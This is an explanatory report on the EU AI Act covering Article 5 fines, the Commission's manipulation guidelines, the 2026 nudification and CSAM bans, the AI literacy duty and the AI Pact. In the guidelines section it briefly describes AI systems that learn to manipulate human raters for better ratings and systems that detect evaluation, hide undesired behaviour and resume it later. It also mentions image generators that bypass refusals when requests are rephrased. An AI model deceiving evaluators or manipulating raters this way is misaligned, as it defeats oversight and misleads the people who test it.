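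A chatbot that makes things up does not necessarily break the ban on deception. The Commission takes the limits of current technology into account, particularly where the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health or elections.

### Who enforces the bans, and the fines

National market surveillance authorities have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for EU institutions. If a case crosses borders, the national authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission can decide whether the practice falls under Article 5.

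The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €1 billion in turnover can be fined up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with €2 million in turnover can be fined at most €140,000. Member states decide whether their public bodies can be fined, and EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

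In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that it had asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they deal with apps that create fake nude images. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The press release lists no cases or fines under Article 5 of the AI Act. According to the release, people can also enforce the new bans directly in court, without waiting for a regulator.

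### Are the guidelines too narrow or too broad?

The argument that the guidelines are too narrow starts with paragraph 57, where the European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the scope of all the bans narrowly. The Commission reasons that violations of the bans interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The point about fines reflects the legal principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the state will punish.

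But the bans exist to protect fundamental rights, and paragraph 51 requires interpreting them in light of those rights. A court could therefore read the bans more widely and the exceptions more strictly, most obviously the training exception for emotion recognition. The legislators did not write that exception, and narrow interpretation of the ban is a weak basis for adding it, though it can justify resolving a doubtful word in the employer's favour.

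The opposite objection is that the Commission stretches the ban on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, yet the guidelines also cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. This could happen because the training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because manipulating the people who rate the system's answers earns it better ratings.

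The Commission argues that the Act bans systems that deploy these techniques, whoever or whatever chose them, and that a harmful "effect" is enough without a harmful objective. The second point is weaker than it looks because "effect" refers to the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" describes the technique, so a harmful effect doesn't remove the requirement that the technique be purposeful. The practical argument is better, because if only human intent counted, a provider could sell a chatbot that it knew had learned to manipulate people and say that nobody had designed it to.

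The Commission reads the ban as excluding manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate precautions where significant harm was likely. That makes the ban work somewhat like a negligence rule. The result is sensible, but a company facing a €35 million fine could fairly complain that Article 5(1)(a) does not mention precautions.

The Commission interprets deceptive techniques broadly enough to include a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, hides its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The ban applies only if the deception also distorts someone's decision and makes significant harm likely. This might happen if a tester approved a dangerous product because of the deception, but the ban would not cover a system that behaves differently in tests and poses no serious danger.

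### The two bans added in 2026

The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include the new bans, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists among the main changes made during the negotiations. Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on them in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), and they have applied since 2 December.

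Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless there is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" from that person to the generation or manipulation itself, so consent to the original photograph is not enough.

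The ban in Article 5(1)(bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in the EU's 2011 directive on the subject. It has no consent exception and does not require an identifiable child. It allows a "without right" defence under national law. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that this defence can cover certain criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. INHOPE is an international network of hotlines for reporting such material.

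Neither provision bans image generators in general. Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to produce the material, as with a "nudification" app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. A provider also breaks the rules if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct known misuse. Deployers break the rules only if they use the system to make such material.

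An image generator that produces fake nudes of real people whenever a user rephrases a refused request would probably fail this test. A provider has a good defence if its safeguards normally work and it promptly fixes a rare failure.

For these two bans, the legislators wrote into law much the same duty to build safeguards that the Commission had derived from Article 5 for the original eight. Providers accused under the older bans could use this to argue that Article 5 did not already contain that duty, because otherwise nobody would have needed to add it.

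In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban on sexualised deepfakes but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The final text partly addresses that concern. Besides the consent rule, Article 5(1b) provides that altering an image does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. Adjusting the colours of an existing nude photograph is therefore not a banned manipulation.

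Others think the ban should go further. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is broad, and they found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a named politician's biography or portrait.

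Shultz and colleagues want the ban to close two gaps: gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and change. A gateway site may only link to someone else's AI system, so it is not obviously a provider or a deployer. The maker of an open-weight model may escape responsibility if users have to modify it significantly before it produces the images. Anyone who offers the modified version as a product would be a provider, but a person who makes an image at home may be outside the Act, depending on whether making it is a crime.

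The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December 2026, the day the bans started to apply. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies will have to comply with the bans for at least five weeks before the guidelines are final.

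## AI literacy and the AI Pact

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to any company that makes an AI system or uses one at work, including the majority that will never engage in a prohibited practice. From 2 February 2025, it required these providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf. The measures had to take into account what those people already knew, and where and on whom they would use the system.

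Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition also mentions "affected persons", such as job applicants whom a company ranks with software. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) lists affected persons among the people who need to be literate, but Article 4 requires the company to train only its recruiters, not the applicants.

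### What the AI Office asked for

The AI Office explained the AI literacy duty in a public webinar on 20 February 2025, almost three weeks after the duty started to apply. According to Inside Privacy, three companies described programmes that combined general awareness training with training for particular roles. A Commission representative encouraged companies to keep records of their training but said staff don't need formal certificates.

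At the event, the Office also launched a "living repository" of company practices, according to the European Commission's *Third AI Pact webinar on AI literacy* (2025). The first examples came from members of the AI Pact, the Commission's voluntary scheme for early compliance. The Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* reports that the collection grew to more than 40 examples after a second survey, which was open to any organisation. The Commission checks only that contributions meet minimum criteria of transparency and reliability, and it warns in *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) that copying a practice creates no presumption of compliance.

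Written guidance took longer. In March, Bloomberg Law's *AI Users Seeking EU Guidance Are Finding Each Other* (2025) reported that some organisations were sharing compliance tips in a small forum because they had no official guidance. The Commission published its questions and answers on 7 May, according to the National Law Review.

In these questions and answers, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, the Commission sets out four minimum steps. One of its examples is a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. The Commission confirms that Article 4 applies and that the employees should know about specific risks such as hallucination, meaning that the chatbot makes things up. It does not work through the example, but a small advertising agency could apply the four steps like this:

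1. **General understanding.** Staff learn what AI is, roughly how a chatbot works, and which AI tools the agency uses.
2. **The organisation's role.** The agency is a deployer, because it uses a system that another company developed.
3. **The risk of the system.** An invented product claim could end up in a published advertisement, so staff need to know how to check claims.
4. **Training that fits the people and the context.** An experienced copywriter may need only a short session. A junior employee who translates into a language she reads poorly needs more help, because she can't easily spot mistakes.

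Article 4 also covers freelancers who use the chatbot on the agency's behalf. The Commission includes contractors, service providers and even clients among the article's "other persons", if they are broadly within the organisation's remit. A practical session and a record of who attended would probably be enough for this agency. Sending everyone the chatbot's instructions might not be enough, because the Commission thinks relying on instructions is often ineffective.

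The agency does not have to test its staff, appoint an AI officer or set up a governance board. The Commission declined to set special requirements for sectors such as finance and health care, though a company's sector and the risks of its systems still affect what its staff need to know. People with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as literate, but the company should still ask whether they know the legal and ethical issues. A company that has a person check its system's output is not exempt, because that person needs the skills to check it.

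The obvious weakness is that the Commission leaves "sufficient" undefined, which interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* criticises for creating "operational ambiguity". Some flexibility was necessary, as no single course would suit both a hospital and an advertising agency. But the Commission, whose answer about ChatGPT is a single sentence, could have described a programme that was enough for a given company and one that was not.

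### Three versions of Article 4

The literacy duty changed more than any other part of the February 2025 rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing it from companies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the proposal would only have required the Commission and member states to encourage companies to act. The Council also preferred a voluntary model, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), but Parliament insisted on keeping a duty for companies.

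| | Original text, from 2 February 2025 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Text in force since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure literacy, to their best extent | Encourage companies to promote literacy | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
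| Level required | "Sufficient", without a definition | None | No specific level for any individual |
| Enforcement against companies | National authorities, planned from August 2026 | None | National authorities |

Cuatrecasas considers the final wording of the AI literacy duty almost identical to Parliament's, while A&O Shearman thinks it is less prescriptive than Parliament wanted. Either way, the duty is binding. A&O Shearman calls it an "obligation of means", which requires a company to make an effort but not to achieve a result.

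The original duty was already close to that, because companies only had to ensure literacy "to their best extent". The main change is that there is no longer a target. Under the original text, an authority could have asked the advertising agency whether its staff knew enough and, if not, whether it could have done more. Now the agency only has to show that it took measures to develop their knowledge and considered their background and how they use the chatbot. An agency that does nothing breaks both versions, but it is less clear whether one generic email would satisfy the current one.

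In the preamble to the amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators argue that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones. They refer to "data" on this burden but give no figures, which makes it hard to judge, since the Commission had never required certificates, tests or formal courses.

The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which could fill the gap that the repository left. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, must now adopt recommendations with common objectives.

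National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4. Officials gave different dates for when this would start. Inside Privacy reported that the webinar speaker said August 2025, but the Commission's questions and answers said August 2026. Under the later timetable, the original duty was never enforceable, because the new text replaced it six days before enforcement began.

The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4. According to Data Protection Report, the European Commission said at the webinar that member states could set penalties in national law, and that poor AI literacy could count against a company that broke another part of the Act. The Commission considers a penalty more likely if poor training led to an incident. People who suffer harm may be able to sue under national law, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

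The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to Cuatrecasas. That could include supervising how a company such as OpenAI meets its literacy duty towards its own staff. A national authority would probably still supervise the advertising agency, which developed neither the chatbot nor the model.

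Deployers of high-risk systems will have a stricter duty. Article 26(2) sets more specific competence and training requirements for them, which the Omnibus did not remove (Lewis Silkin, 2026). If the agency starts ranking job applicants with AI, the people overseeing that system will need suitable training once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

### How the AI Pact works

The Commission made its first call for interest in the AI Pact in November 2023, while negotiators were still working on the AI Act. Around 700 companies showed interest, according to Kroet's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* (2024). heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* describes the Pact as the flagship project of Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner.

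The Commission divides the Pact into two pillars. Pillar I is a network open to any organisation, including universities, charities and public bodies. Members attend webinars, exchange practices and tell the AI Office about problems. Pillar II is for companies that provide or deploy AI systems and are willing to make public pledges. Only these companies can attend its workshops.

Every company that signs makes three core pledges, which the European Commission's *AI Pact* lists:

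- to adopt an AI governance strategy that promotes the use of AI and prepares for compliance with the Act
- to identify and map AI systems that are likely to be high-risk
- to promote AI literacy among staff

Companies can add optional pledges on matters such as human oversight, reducing risks and labelling deepfakes. The AI Office drafted the pledges and revised them after feedback from the network. The pledges are not legally binding, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty under the Pact.

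The first companies signed the pledges on 25 September 2024. A little over four months later, Article 4 made AI literacy a legal duty for all of them, so the literacy pledge lost most of its purpose as a voluntary commitment. The other two core pledges still go beyond what the law requires of most companies.

### Who signed

The European Commission announced the first signatories, of which there were more than 100, in *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). By 15 December 2025, more than 230 organisations had made pledges and 3,265 had joined the Pact as a whole, according to the Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). Only about one member in fourteen had made pledges, so the larger figure mostly measures interest in the network.

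The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* shows that 63 percent of signatories are from the EU and 23 percent from the United States. Most signatories both provide and deploy AI systems, and more than half work in software or IT services. They are therefore not typical of the companies that Article 4 covers, many of which only use AI.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the AI Pact at the start, but Meta and Apple did not. Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* reported that a Meta spokesperson told Euractiv the company had not ruled out joining later. TechRadar's *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up* reported that Meta was open to future discussions. Neither statement gives Meta's reason for staying out, and Silicon Republic reported no explanation from Apple.

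Meta, Apple, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral were still missing from the Commission's list in July 2026. Their absence isn't good evidence that they oppose the Act. Sioli told CSIS that Anthropic and Mistral had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, which deals more directly with their main products.

### Webinars as a source of guidance

The Pact's webinars became one of the AI Office's main ways of explaining the Act. The European Commission's *AI Pact Events* lists two introductory sessions in November and December 2024. The December session covered what companies had to do by February 2025, but the guidelines on the AI system definition and the bans did not exist yet. The webinar on AI literacy followed in February.

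On 3 April 2025 the Office scheduled a 90-minute session on both sets of guidelines. It was to cover how the Commission interprets the banned practices, what falls outside them, and how the bans fit into the Act's risk-based approach. By then, the definition and the bans had applied for two months.

The Office had planned monthly webinars from January 2025. By mid-December the Pact had held seven in all, with more than 36,000 views. That is a lot of views for technical legal guidance, although views don't measure how many people watched or what they learned. The Commission says the sessions also helped it design the AI Act Service Desk and the Single Information Platform, which provide online help with the Act.

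Webinars work better for general explanations than for precise legal questions. The conflicting enforcement dates for Article 4 show the risk of relying on a spoken answer, though this mistake would only have made companies prepare too early.

### Sioli's remarks

Sioli has said little on record about AI literacy or the Pact. In her CSIS interview, she mentioned skills only as part of the EU's wider AI policy, noting that both Europe and the United States support education programmes. She did not discuss Article 4 or the Pact.

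The AI Office held an event in Brussels on 15 December 2025 for the Pact's first anniversary. Lam (2026), an employee of the signatory Jus Mundi, names two speakers from the Office in *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary*. Elinor Wahal presented the pledgers' results, and Thierry Boulangé, acting head of the regulation unit, discussed preparations for the Act and its simplification. Lam reports no remarks by Sioli.

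Her closest comments concern the code of practice for general-purpose models, which is also voluntary. She told CSIS that signing it creates "a certain trust that goes in both directions". That doesn't automatically apply to the Pact, because the Commission and member states have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance with legal duties, a status Pact pledges don't have.

### What the pledges achieved

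The Commission argues that the Pact makes compliance easier by encouraging companies to prepare early. Companies need time to find their AI systems, assign responsibility for them and train staff, and they can learn from each other as they do. According to the Commission, signatories ran training programmes and adapted their existing data protection processes, and larger companies shared tools and expertise with smaller ones. The first examples in the literacy repository also came from the Pact, and companies outside the Pact can use them.

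The evidence for wider success is weaker. The Commission says that all signatories have started internal processes to meet the three core pledges. But by the anniversary it had received only 105 reports from more than 230 signatories, because newer members had not yet reached their twelve-month deadline. The reports alone therefore can't support that claim. The companies also wrote the reports themselves, and starting a process is easier than fulfilling a pledge.

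The Commission also says that more than half of signatories went beyond their core commitments. It had already said in September 2024 that more than half had made additional pledges, so the later figure may largely reflect what companies promised when they joined rather than what they did afterwards.

Even accurate reports would not show how much the Pact changed what companies did. Companies that volunteer are probably more interested in compliance than others, and some would have done the same work without signing. To measure the Pact's effect, the Commission would need to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. It has published a short overview of achievements, but no such comparison.

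Participants at the anniversary event also discussed research on training from the London School of Economics. Lam reports that employees with AI tools but no training saved about five hours a week, while those who also had training saved eleven. That suggests a business reason for literacy, but companies may train the employees who already use AI most, which could explain part of the gap. The figures also measure productivity, whereas Article 4 is equally about risks.

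heise online notes that companies often join voluntary schemes to avoid stricter rules. Signing the Pact could not have prevented the AI Act, which was already in force by September 2024. It did give companies a way to influence later changes, though. The Commission says that signatories' feedback, including on the cost of compliance, contributed to the Digital Omnibus proposal. That feedback may have been justified, especially as companies complained about late standards and guidance. Still, a scheme for early compliance also helped make the case for later deadlines.

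### A longer wait for the high-risk rules

Companies can sign the pledges until the Act fully applies. The Omnibus postponed the last high-risk rules to August 2028, so the Pact could stay open a year longer than planned.

The delay gives companies that pledged to map their high-risk systems more time to act on what they find. A company that identifies a high-risk hiring tool now can still change or replace it well before December 2027. But the delay also weakens the incentive to start early, since companies that waited have gained time and those that prepared for the original date may have spent money sooner than necessary.

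Organisations will need to review some of their early mapping because the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways AI in a regulated product can qualify as high-risk. The preamble now excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation. A manufacturer that mapped such a feature as high-risk in 2025 may be able to reclassify it, but would first have to check whether a failure could endanger people or property.

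The longer timetable also makes the reporting arrangements look weak. The Pact's published terms mention a progress report after twelve months but no later one. A company that signed in September 2024 could stay on the public list for almost four years, until August 2028, having reported on its own progress only once.
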